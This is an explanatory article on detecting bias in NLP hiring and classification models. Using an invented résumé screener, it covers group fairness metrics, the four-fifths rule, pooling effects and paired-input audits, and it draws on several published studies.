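# Bias detection and explainability in natural language processing: methods and their limits

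## What bias means in a language model and what an explanation can answer

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing concerned with programs that sort, translate, answer or write text. Bias detection in NLP means finding out whether such a program treats people differently according to race, gender, religion, age or some other trait. Explainability is the attempt to find out why a program gave a particular output. The two often go together, because someone who discovers that a hiring program rejects more women will want to know whether the cause was the applications, the program or its training.

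One of the best-known cases is a hiring tool built at Amazon. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team there had been building programs to review résumés since 2014, and that its experimental tool gave each applicant one to five stars. According to the Oman Observer's version of the report, *Amazon scraps gender-biased secret AI recruiting tool*, the system penalised résumés that included the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms, but this did not guarantee that they would not sort people in some other discriminatory way. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. In 2026, a US federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims over the AI hiring tools of the software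 company Workday, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

An invented résumé screener, loosely modelled on Amazon's, illustrates most of the difficulties. A firm wants to hire an accountant, and its model classifies each résumé as "interview" or "reject". One résumé lists the name Aisha Khan, "women's chess club, captain", and six years in accounting. Gender, religion and ethnicity are *sensitive attributes*, meaning traits that should not sway the decision. The résumé states none of them outright, but the name and the club are *proxies*, which are details that carry information about a sensitive attribute. The firm has good reason to consider the accounting record, but even that can act as a proxy, for instance through a gap in employment after the birth of a child.

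### From a résumé to a decision

Before a model can process the résumé, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; "women's" may become "women" and "'s". A *text classifier* takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. A *language model* assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by picking one, adding it to the text and predicting again. The firm could use either kind. With a language model, it would supply the résumé with instructions and read the answer.

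The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Words with related meanings, such as "king" and "queen", get lists that lie close together, as Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Explainability in Practice*. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer recomputes every token's list and mixes in information from other tokens, so partway up the stack the numbers for "captain" may also reflect that the club was for women. The list for a given token at a given layer is an *internal state*, or activation. What each layer computes depends on the model's *weights*, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one résumé to the next.

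Training usually happens in stages. *Pretraining* adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting tokens across an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as old résumés and recruiters' decisions on them. In *preference training*, people or other models compare possible answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that these later stages contain a political philosophy whether or not the engineers intend one, because somebody has to decide whose judgement determines which answer is better.

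A much simpler model shows what people hope to get from an explanation. Suppose the firm used logistic regression, which adds up a fixed number for each detail in the application. The sum starts at −0.5. The accounting record adds 1.0, the women's chess club subtracts 0.8 and the name subtracts 0.1, for a total *z* of −0.4. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns that into a probability of 0.40 for "interview". With a cut-off of 0.5, the answer is "reject". Without the club, the total would be +0.4, the probability 0.60 and the answer "interview".

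Anyone with access to this model can read the explanation off the sum, but must interpret the individual numbers with care. Mohammadi and colleagues note that when several words tend to occur together and jointly predict an outcome, each may get only a small number. A penalty on women could be spread across a club, a college and a first name, with no single number large enough to look serious. Large language models have billions of weights but no fixed number for each word, since the effect of a token depends on the tokens around it. Many explanation methods are designed to produce an account about as readable as the sum, but that account can be wrong.

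### Bias as a difference and bias as a wrong

Whether the invented model's −0.8 for the chess club counts as "bias" depends on which of two meanings is intended. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complained that people use the word sometimes to describe and sometimes to condemn, which confuses debates about what to do. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define the neutral sense as a systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact, relative to some norm or standard. Deviating from a statistical standard isn't necessarily morally wrong, and a model that meets the standard can still be morally unacceptable. For example, a screener that perfectly reproduced the decisions of recruiters who turned women away would have no statistical error when measured against those decisions.

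For measurement, the neutral sense of bias is more useful. In this sense, bias is a systematic difference in a model's behaviour linked to a social group, whether or not the difference is unjust. But measuring it still involves value judgements, because choosing which groups to compare means judging which differences matter. The screener might well treat long and short résumés differently, and few people would call that bias. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP and argued that analysing bias is "an inherently normative process", in which researchers treat some behaviours as good and others as harmful even when they don't state their reasons.

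The survey also shows that researchers had used the same label, "racial bias", for word representations that place African American names nearer to unpleasant words, sentiment programs whose scores shift with the names in a sentence, and toxicity detectors that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The toxicity case differs from the other two because the group in question wrote the text rather than being mentioned in it.

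Blodgett and colleagues sorted the papers by the kind of harm they addressed. *Allocational harms* arise when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. *Representational harms* arise when a system portrays a group less favourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. If the screener rejects Khan because of the chess club, the harm is allocational. If the same model also summarised the applicants and described the women as helpful and the men as able, that would be a representational harm even if everybody got an interview.

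Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Fifty gave stereotyping as a motivation, and 58 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some papers justified measuring stereotypes by their supposed effect on later tasks, typically résumé filtering, without measuring that effect. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because finding a stereotype in a model's word associations does not show who will get an interview. Blodgett and colleagues recommended treating representational harms as harmful in their own right and stating in each case what is harmful, to whom and why.

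Most researchers did not take up the second half of that advice. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical one. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) cites that figure and argues that bias is too limited an idea to fully diagnose how language models behave.

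### Five claims that one finding can suggest

The sentence "the screener is biased against women" can mean at least five different things. Supporting them requires different evidence and different kinds of access to the model.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes differ between groups | Decisions on many résumés, and the group of each applicant | Outputs only |
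| An attribute in the input caused the difference | Decisions on résumés that differ in that attribute and nothing else | Outputs only, but on inputs the tester chooses |
| An internal component carries it | A change in the decisions when the tester alters that component | Weights and internal states |
| A training source produced it | A change in the model when someone removes that source and retrains, or a sound estimate of that change | Training data, and usually the weights |
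| It is unjust | A standard of fairness, and an argument that the standard applies | Whatever the standard calls for; access alone never settles it |

The first two can easily diverge. The screener could interview fewer women because it counts years of experience and the women who applied had fewer of them. Group metrics, which compare rates of outcomes or errors between groups, would then show a difference although the name and the club had no effect. The screener could also count the club against some women and a first name in favour of others, so that the totals match while individual decisions depend on gender.

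Even the modest claim that outcomes differ holds only for the test used. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women. They counted how often stereotyped keywords appeared and took 5% as the rate at which a typical audit would flag a problem. All four groups exceeded that rate when the model continued a story, and none did when it wrote a human-resources memo. An auditor who tried only one kind of task could have published either result, and it would have been correct for that task. Likewise, a difference in the screener's decisions holds only for the job, instructions and résumés tested.

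Finding the cause of a difference requires changing something. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, explain that if a factor is a true cause of an outcome, intervening to change the factor changes the outcome. A log of past decisions is enough to compare groups, but testing a causal claim requires querying the model again with the relevant detail changed. The same logic applies inside the model. An internal state may encode that Khan is a woman, because that information is in her résumé, but the decision may not use it.

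The origin of a bias need not be the training data. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, lists other stages at which bias can enter: the choice of problem, the design of the algorithm, the building of the model and its use. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a university that predicts "student success". If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, admission decisions based on predicted first-year grades may hurt them more than decisions based on predicted second-year grades. The accounting firm makes a similar choice when it decides whether a "good hire" is someone the recruiters liked or someone who stayed five years. Stinson also separates where a bias sits from who is responsible for it. Finding a bias in a dataset does little to show whether the people who gathered the data behaved badly.

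Stinson describes two cases in which the same rule, alphabetical order, acted as a proxy for ethnicity but caused injustice in only one. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned online pupils to virtual classrooms alphabetically, then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait two extra weeks for classes to start. Stinson also supervised an exam in a hall where alphabetical order had grouped about 80 students with Z surnames, all but one of them Asian. These students were not disadvantaged, because they had the same desks, lighting and paper as everyone else.

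A judgement of injustice therefore needs a baseline, and people disagree about which to use. Neuman lists equal treatment, demographic proportionality, individual desert, historical repair and need among the candidates, and observes that treating groups differently can be either discrimination or a necessary accommodation. For example, if the firm told its screener to ignore gaps for maternity leave, it would deliberately treat some women differently. In policy and advocacy, calling an algorithm biased makes moral demands on other people, for instance to repair it or to compensate its victims. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues against imposing egalitarian accounts of bias on people through such demands. An auditor who wants to call the screener unjust has to name a standard and defend it, because more tests of the model will not supply one.

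### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Explanations are relevant mainly to the causal claims. Balkır and colleagues describe explanation methods as attempts to pinpoint which parts of the input, the model or the training data most influenced an output. Some need only the inputs and outputs, while others depend on the model's internal structure. With either kind, the question is whether the explanation is true of the model.

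In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. If a manager were told that the simple version of the screener rejected Khan for lack of accounting experience, the manager would probably find the explanation plausible. But it would be unfaithful, because her accounting record raised her score by 1.0 and the chess club lowered it enough for her to be rejected.

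According to Jacovi and Goldberg, an explanation that seems plausible but misrepresents the model's reasoning may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that looked like nonsense would at least give the judge a reason to doubt it.

Asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness. If the raters already understood how the model reached its output, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking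 highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will fail on some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

Despite these doubts about the tools, very little research had tested them on questions of fairness by 2022. Balkır and colleagues found that papers on explainability often named fairness as a reason for the work but usually did not explain how an explanation would make a model fairer. They searched the main archive of NLP conference papers for work that cited the leading explanation methods and mentioned fairness or bias. Only a handful of the papers they found used an explanation to investigate a bias. All of these used word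 attribution, which scores how much each word of the input contributed to a prediction, and all but one applied it to a few examples as a demonstration. Nearly all the work, including studies added from outside the search, concerned hate speech detection.

Some of the limits of using explanations to find bias are practical. Most methods explain one decision at a time, so the user must already suspect a bias to pick a revealing case, and then cannot easily tell how far the finding extends. People can also fail to recognise a bias when the explanation displays it. If a hate-speech detector flags a slur that members of a group use among themselves, anyone who does not know of that usage will see the slur as a good reason for the decision. Developers can also manipulate explanations to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute, a practice known as *fairwashing*.

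Balkır and colleagues also see a mismatch in what the two fields mean by fairness, which they illustrate with a résumé sorter. Most fairness metrics concern outcomes, such as whether the sorter accepts men and women at the same rate, while explanations concern procedure, such as whether it relies on skills or on names and pronouns. Because they lack a better definition of fair procedure, researchers mostly check whether the model uses words explicitly linked to a group. For Khan's résumé, that means looking for her name or the word "women's" among the words that influenced the decision. A model could pass this check and still reject women more often by relying on employment gaps or the names of colleges.

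## Comparing outcomes and errors between groups

An auditor can get the most direct evidence of bias by running a model on many real or labelled texts, sorting the results by group and comparing the rates. Data on group membership is often harder to get than the model's decisions.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the accounting job, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The firm counts anyone with at least five years in accounting as qualified, which covers 300 people in group A and 100 in group B. The screener selects 240 qualified and 60 unqualified applicants from group A, and 80 qualified and 60 unqualified applicants from group B. Aisha Khan, who has six years in accounting, is one of the 20 qualified applicants in group B whom the screener rejects.

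| Group metric | What it measures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the model selects | 300/600 = 50% | 140/400 = 35% |
| True positive rate | Share of qualified applicants whom it selects | 240/300 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants whom it selects | 60/300 = 20% | 60/300 = 20% |
| Precision | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 240/300 = 80% | 80/140 = 57% |

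*Equal selection*, also called statistical or demographic parity, requires the same selection rate in each group. *Equal error rates*, or equalised odds, requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The screener has equal error rates but not equal selection, and its precision also differs between the groups. The firm could truthfully say that a qualified applicant in either group has an 80% chance of an interview, even though members of group B get interviews at 70% of the rate of group A.

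Only the selection rate can be calculated without labels for who was qualified. In live hiring, those labels are usually missing for the people who matter most, the rejected applicants, because the firm never learns how they would have done the job. Labelled datasets avoid this problem by giving every text an answer treated as correct, but any prejudice in those answers carries over into the audit. The same would happen if the firm treated its recruiters' past decisions as correct.

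### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict in the table comes from the *base rate*, which is the share of each group that is qualified: 50% in group A and 25% in group B. A group's selection rate follows from its base rate *p* and the two error-related rates:

selection rate = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

The selection rate is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.50 for group A and 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35 for group B. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap in selection rates equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates, here 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. The gap disappears if the base rates match, or if the model is useless because it selects unqualified people as readily as qualified ones.

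Precision runs into the same obstacle. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova rearranged the definitions into one equation:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If two groups have the same true positive rate, false positive rate and precision, they must also have the same *p*/(1 − *p*), and therefore the same base rate *p*. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a model that never selects anyone unqualified.

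The firm could equalize either selection rates or precision, but each change would leave the groups unequal on another measure. To equalize selection rates, it could interview 200 people from group B, or 50%. But group B contains only 100 qualified applicants, so its precision could be at most 50%, against 80% for group A. Or the firm could set a stricter standard for group B until precision reached 80%. If that meant selecting 60 qualified and 15 unqualified applicants, a qualified member of group B would have a 60% chance of an interview, and the group's selection rate would fall to about 19%.

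Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The program's maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in either group. Both sides had measured correctly, and because the recorded rates of reoffending differed, no adjustment to an imperfect program could have satisfied both. The records were also open to argument because they counted arrests and charges, which depend on where the police look.

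An auditor who reports only one group metric is making a judgment about what counts as fair. Equal error rates give qualified applicants the same chance of being selected whatever their group, provided the definition of "qualified" is trustworthy. Someone who thinks the definition unfairly excludes one group has more reason to compare selection rates.

### The four-fifths ratio

US regulators have long used a rule of thumb for selection rates. The *impact ratio* divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and under the *four-fifths rule* a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of *adverse impact*. As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, set out the test, the difference must also be statistically significant. They measure this with

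*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √( *s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *s* the selection rate of both groups together. A *z* of 1.96 or more counts as significant, because chance alone would produce so large a gap in either direction only about 5% of the time.

The screener's ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. With *s* = 0.44, *z* is about 4.7, so the result is adverse impact by both tests. If each group had only 20 applicants, with 10 selected from A and 7 from B, the ratio would still be 0.70, but *z* would be about 0.96 and the auditor could not rule out chance.

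A ratio of selection rates can also mislead when the rates are very high or very low. Selection rates of 98% and 94% give a reassuring ratio of 0.96, although the model rejects one group three times as often as the other. Rates of 2% and 1.5% give 0.75, which counts as a failure even though the difference is only one applicant in 200. An audit should therefore report the rates and the counts beside the ratio.

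The four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that four federal bodies adopted in 1978, is losing its official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' approach was inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and the government's personnel office then removed them from its own regulations, as the law firm NT Lakis reported in *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The rescission includes the four-fifths rule, but employers remain liable under Title VII for practices with a disparate impact, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines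 and the four-fifths rule*. The calculation is as useful as before, but a ratio of 0.79 or 0.81 never settled whether an employer had broken the law, and it now carries even less legal weight.

### What pooling hides

Suppose the firm uses the screener for two jobs, accountant and receptionist, and each job draws 100 applicants from each group. For accountants, the screener selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. For receptionists, it selects 30% of group A and 50% of group B. Across both jobs, it selects 80 of the 200 applicants from each group, or 40%, so the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 1.0, even though it is 0.6 within each job.

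Pooling can also create a gap. If a model selects half of all applicants for one job and a tenth for another, without regard to group, a group that mostly applies for the second job will have a much lower overall selection rate. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) describes such a case at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and the department-level figures did not show a general bias against them.

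Bommasani and colleagues found the first kind of error in real hiring data. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software assessed 3.4 million applicants for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Pymetrics trained classifiers on gameplay rather than text to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The researchers warn that résumé screening may behave differently, so their figures don't estimate bias in language models. Their point about pooling still applies to those models.

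Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The ratio of these rates, 0.90, was well above the threshold and agreed with an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.32% against Asian applicants. Those positions were popular, receiving 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have advanced another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

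Such figures depend on whether they count applicants or applications. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to an affected position. In the paper, 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to affected positions, and the share of Black applicants who applied to one is 30.70%.

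When the data are split into hundreds of positions, some large gaps will appear by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. About 62% of applicants did not identify as members of any of the four groups studied, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that their totals are probably too low as a result. That seems right for the number of people affected, but the rates could shift in either direction if people who disclose their race differ from people who don't.

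Pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from every model before using it. In a study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven of the models and confirmed that the training included a constraint for this purpose. But a model that passes a check on its developers' data can still fail on the people who actually apply.

Even position-by-position rates leave out what happens to individuals. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same comparison on data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that data, the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was about what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in too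 many ways to isolate the cause, but reliance on a single vendor is a plausible one. Group metrics cannot detect these repeated rejections, since two groups can have identical selection rates while the same few people in each are rejected every time.

The study has no measure of how good the applicants were, so it can compare selection rates but not true positive rates, false positive rates or precision.

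### Error rates in text classifiers

For text, the standard test of error rates is predicting people's occupations from their biographies, a task close to résumé screening. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected almost 400,000 online biographies covering 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. The first sentence of each biography stated the occupation, so the researchers took the correct label from it and showed the classifiers only the rest. They then compared true positive rates for women and men, such as the share of female surgeons and the share of male surgeons that a classifier recognised as surgeons.

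The classifiers tended to recognise women less often than men in male-dominated occupations, and the gap grew with the imbalance. It persisted after the researchers removed names and pronouns, so other words must have acted as proxies for gender. Such a gap can compound an existing imbalance. If women were 15% of surgeons, and a classifier recognised 55% of the female surgeons and 70% of the male ones, women would make up only about 12% of the surgeons a recruiter found with it.

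These were small classifiers trained for a single task, and their results are little guide to how current language models behave. Researchers kept using the dataset to test methods of reducing bias. Jourdan's 2024 doctoral thesis on fairness in NLP, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, used it to study the effect of the amount of training data. The standard metrics were inconsistent, particularly on smaller datasets, and the apparent bias depended on the choice of metric. Jourdan turned to explainability partly for that reason.

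The problem of labels is more acute for toxicity classifiers, which flag abusive posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as other tweets. The natural metric is the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the model flags, because a false positive can silence someone who has done nothing wrong.

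But the human labels in the training data were already skewed against African American English. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race were less likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive. If annotators have marked a harmless tweet as offensive, flagging it counts as a true positive. The measured false positive rate then understates the harm, and a classifier will look fairer the more closely it imitates the annotators.

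*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods for removing bias from toxicity detectors and found that they did little to prevent biased behaviour. Correcting the labels worked better, even when the correction was automatic and rather crude. Before comparing error rates, an auditor should therefore have people who know the dialect check a sample of the labels.

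### Intersecting groups and small samples

A model can satisfy a group metric for gender and for ethnicity and still treat people with some combination of the two badly. Suppose, using the figures from the two jobs above, that the model selects 50% of men and 30% of women in ethnic group X, and 30% of men and 50% of women in ethnic group Y. If the four subgroups are the same size, men, women, group X and group Y will all have a selection rate of 40%. Computer scientists call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit a party. Khan could be at a disadvantage as a Muslim woman even if the screener selected Muslims at the same rate as non-Muslims and women at the same rate as men.

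Measuring every combination of characteristics can remedy this only if there are enough people in each group. Two genders, five ethnic groups, six religions and four age bands make 240 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would leave an average of about four in each. Suppose eight applicants are Muslim women and the screener selects two. The selection rate is 25%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 59%, which is compatible with both severe disadvantage and none. The true positive rate is even less certain because it uses only the qualified members of the group. If two of the eight are qualified, changing one decision about them moves the rate by 50 percentage points.

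Cautious answers from language models are another source of missing data. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions about people described by race and gender, or by race and social class. Some questions, such as who had stolen merchandise, did not contain enough information to pick out either person, so the correct answer was that nobody could tell. The models usually gave that answer, which left too few answers naming a person for the comparisons between subgroups to be informative.

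When the text did contain the answer, the models' accuracy depended on whether that answer fitted a stereotype. On questions about race and class, they were more accurate when the right answer matched the stereotype, but on questions about race and gender, five of the six were more accurate when it went against the stereotype. An auditor who tested only one pair of attributes and assumed the result held for the other would have been wrong.

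### New York City's required audit

New York City makes employers calculate some of these numbers. Its Local Law 144 of 2021, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the nation, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent bias audit no more than a year old, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

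The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not itself forbid an employer to use a tool that scores 0.70. It does not require error rates, and the auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's worked example appears to merge data from several employers, a step that concealed adverse impact at pymetrics. They also cite research finding that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it covers their tools.

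### From a gap to its cause

The gap between 50% and 35% would look the same whether the screener penalised mentions of a women's chess club or counted years of experience. An auditor can narrow the possibilities by comparing applicants with the same experience. They may still differ in college, former employers or writing style, and the auditor can't adjust for details nobody recorded. Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. If the model penalises career breaks, and women have more of them, comparing only people with equal breaks hides that penalty. To learn whether Khan missed out on an interview because of the chess club, the auditor has to resubmit her résumé without it.

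## Changing one personal detail and comparing the model's decisions

A *paired-input test* compares a model's answers to two versions of a text that differ in one attribute. For Khan, the test would compare the screener's decisions on her original résumé and on a copy that says "chess club" instead of "women's chess club". If the screener always rejects the original and accepts the copy, the word "women's" caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

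The method comes from experiments on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 fictitious résumés under randomly assigned names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) recounts that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and that improving a résumé helped applicants with White-sounding names much more. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would have noticed, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could only compare averages across many employers. An auditor can run a language model without memory of earlier requests, give it both versions of every résumé, and see which individual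 decisions change.

### Building the pairs

The procedure runs as follows.

1. The auditor chooses a signal for the attribute, such as a first name, a pronoun, a club or an outright statement. This choice limits the conclusion, because a model that ignores first names may still react to a club.
2. The auditor writes two versions of each résumé that differ only in the signal. Even this can be awkward. "Chess club" is a natural phrase but doesn't say that the members are men, while "men's chess club" does say so but is rare enough that the model might react to its oddity.
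3. The auditor balances everything else. Each signal has to appear with every résumé, and if the model sees several candidates at once, each signal has to appear equally often in every position on the list.
4. The auditor collects decisions on as many different résumés as possible. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so an auditor should also submit identical copies to see how often the answer changes for no reason. Running ten résumés a hundred times each is no substitute for a thousand résumés, since the result could depend on peculiarities of those ten.
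5. The auditor tests whether chance could easily have produced the gap.
6. An auditor who tests many attributes sets a stricter threshold for each.
7. The auditor reports the smallest effect that the test could reliably have detected. Otherwise readers cannot tell a fair model from a weak test.

### Counting the decisions that flip

Suppose the auditor makes two versions of each of 1,000 accounting résumés, one listing a women's chess club and the other a chess club.

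| | "Women's chess club": interview | "Women's chess club": reject |
|---|---|---|
| "Chess club": interview | 360 | 40 |
| "Chess club": reject | 20 | 580 |

The screener selects 40% of the "chess club" versions and 38% of the "women's chess club" versions. The gap is 2 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold.

*McNemar's test* ignores the 940 pairs in which both versions got the same answer. If the word "women's" had no effect, each of the other 60 pairs would be as likely to flip one way as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

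(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1% of the time, so *p* is about 0.01. If the auditor had treated the two sets of résumés as unrelated groups and used the *z* formula for selection rates, *z* would have been only 0.92, far from significant. Pairing removes the differences between applicants, which are the main source of noise in the unpaired comparison.

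Suppose the chess club was one of 20 attributes the auditor tested. Even if none of them had any effect, 20 independent tests would have a 64% chance of producing at least one *p* below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. The chess club result doesn't meet that threshold, and at the same rate of flips, the auditor would need about 1,400 pairs to meet it.

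Failing the corrected test does not show that the word is harmless. At the ordinary threshold, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.8 × √60/1,000, or 2.2 points. At the corrected threshold, the gap must be about 3 points for the same chance of detection, and the test would miss a true gap of 2 points roughly two times in three.

The gap also understates how many decisions changed. The outcome changed with the wording for 60 applicants, or 6%. If 30 pairs had flipped each way, the gap and the statistic would both have been zero, even though 60 people's interviews would still have depended on one word, chance variation between runs, or both.

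### Two audits with different answers

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started from a setting in which earlier researchers had found little bias. They gave language models real résumés from the IT sector, added names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Each prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, one of which forbade both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups. Interview rates still differed between groups by only about 2 percentage points or less.

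Karvonen and Marks then made the task more like real hiring by adding a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. With details about Meta in the prompt, the racial gap in the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for a line or two of reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also demanded strict selection. They suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but deleting them made little difference.

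The models' greater strictness in the realistic setting could explain part of the change. In the simple setting, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, and a preference can't alter many decisions when nearly everyone passes. In the realistic setting, they accepted between 40% and 83%. Acceptance also depends on the applicant's margin in the additive version of the accounting screener, where Khan misses the interview because she loses 0.8 for the women's chess club. An applicant whose accounting record is worth 2.0 instead of 1.0 drops from +1.4 to +0.6 but still gets an interview. Testing only strong applicants would therefore reveal no bias in this screener.

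By contrast, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no statistically significant difference in any of its 36 planned comparisons between groups after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The study made 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. It used 12 synthetic profiles in each field and showed each one under 40 names. The models scored the profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates at a time, with four group comparisons for each format in each field. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black candidates 0.2 percentage points less often than White ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more.

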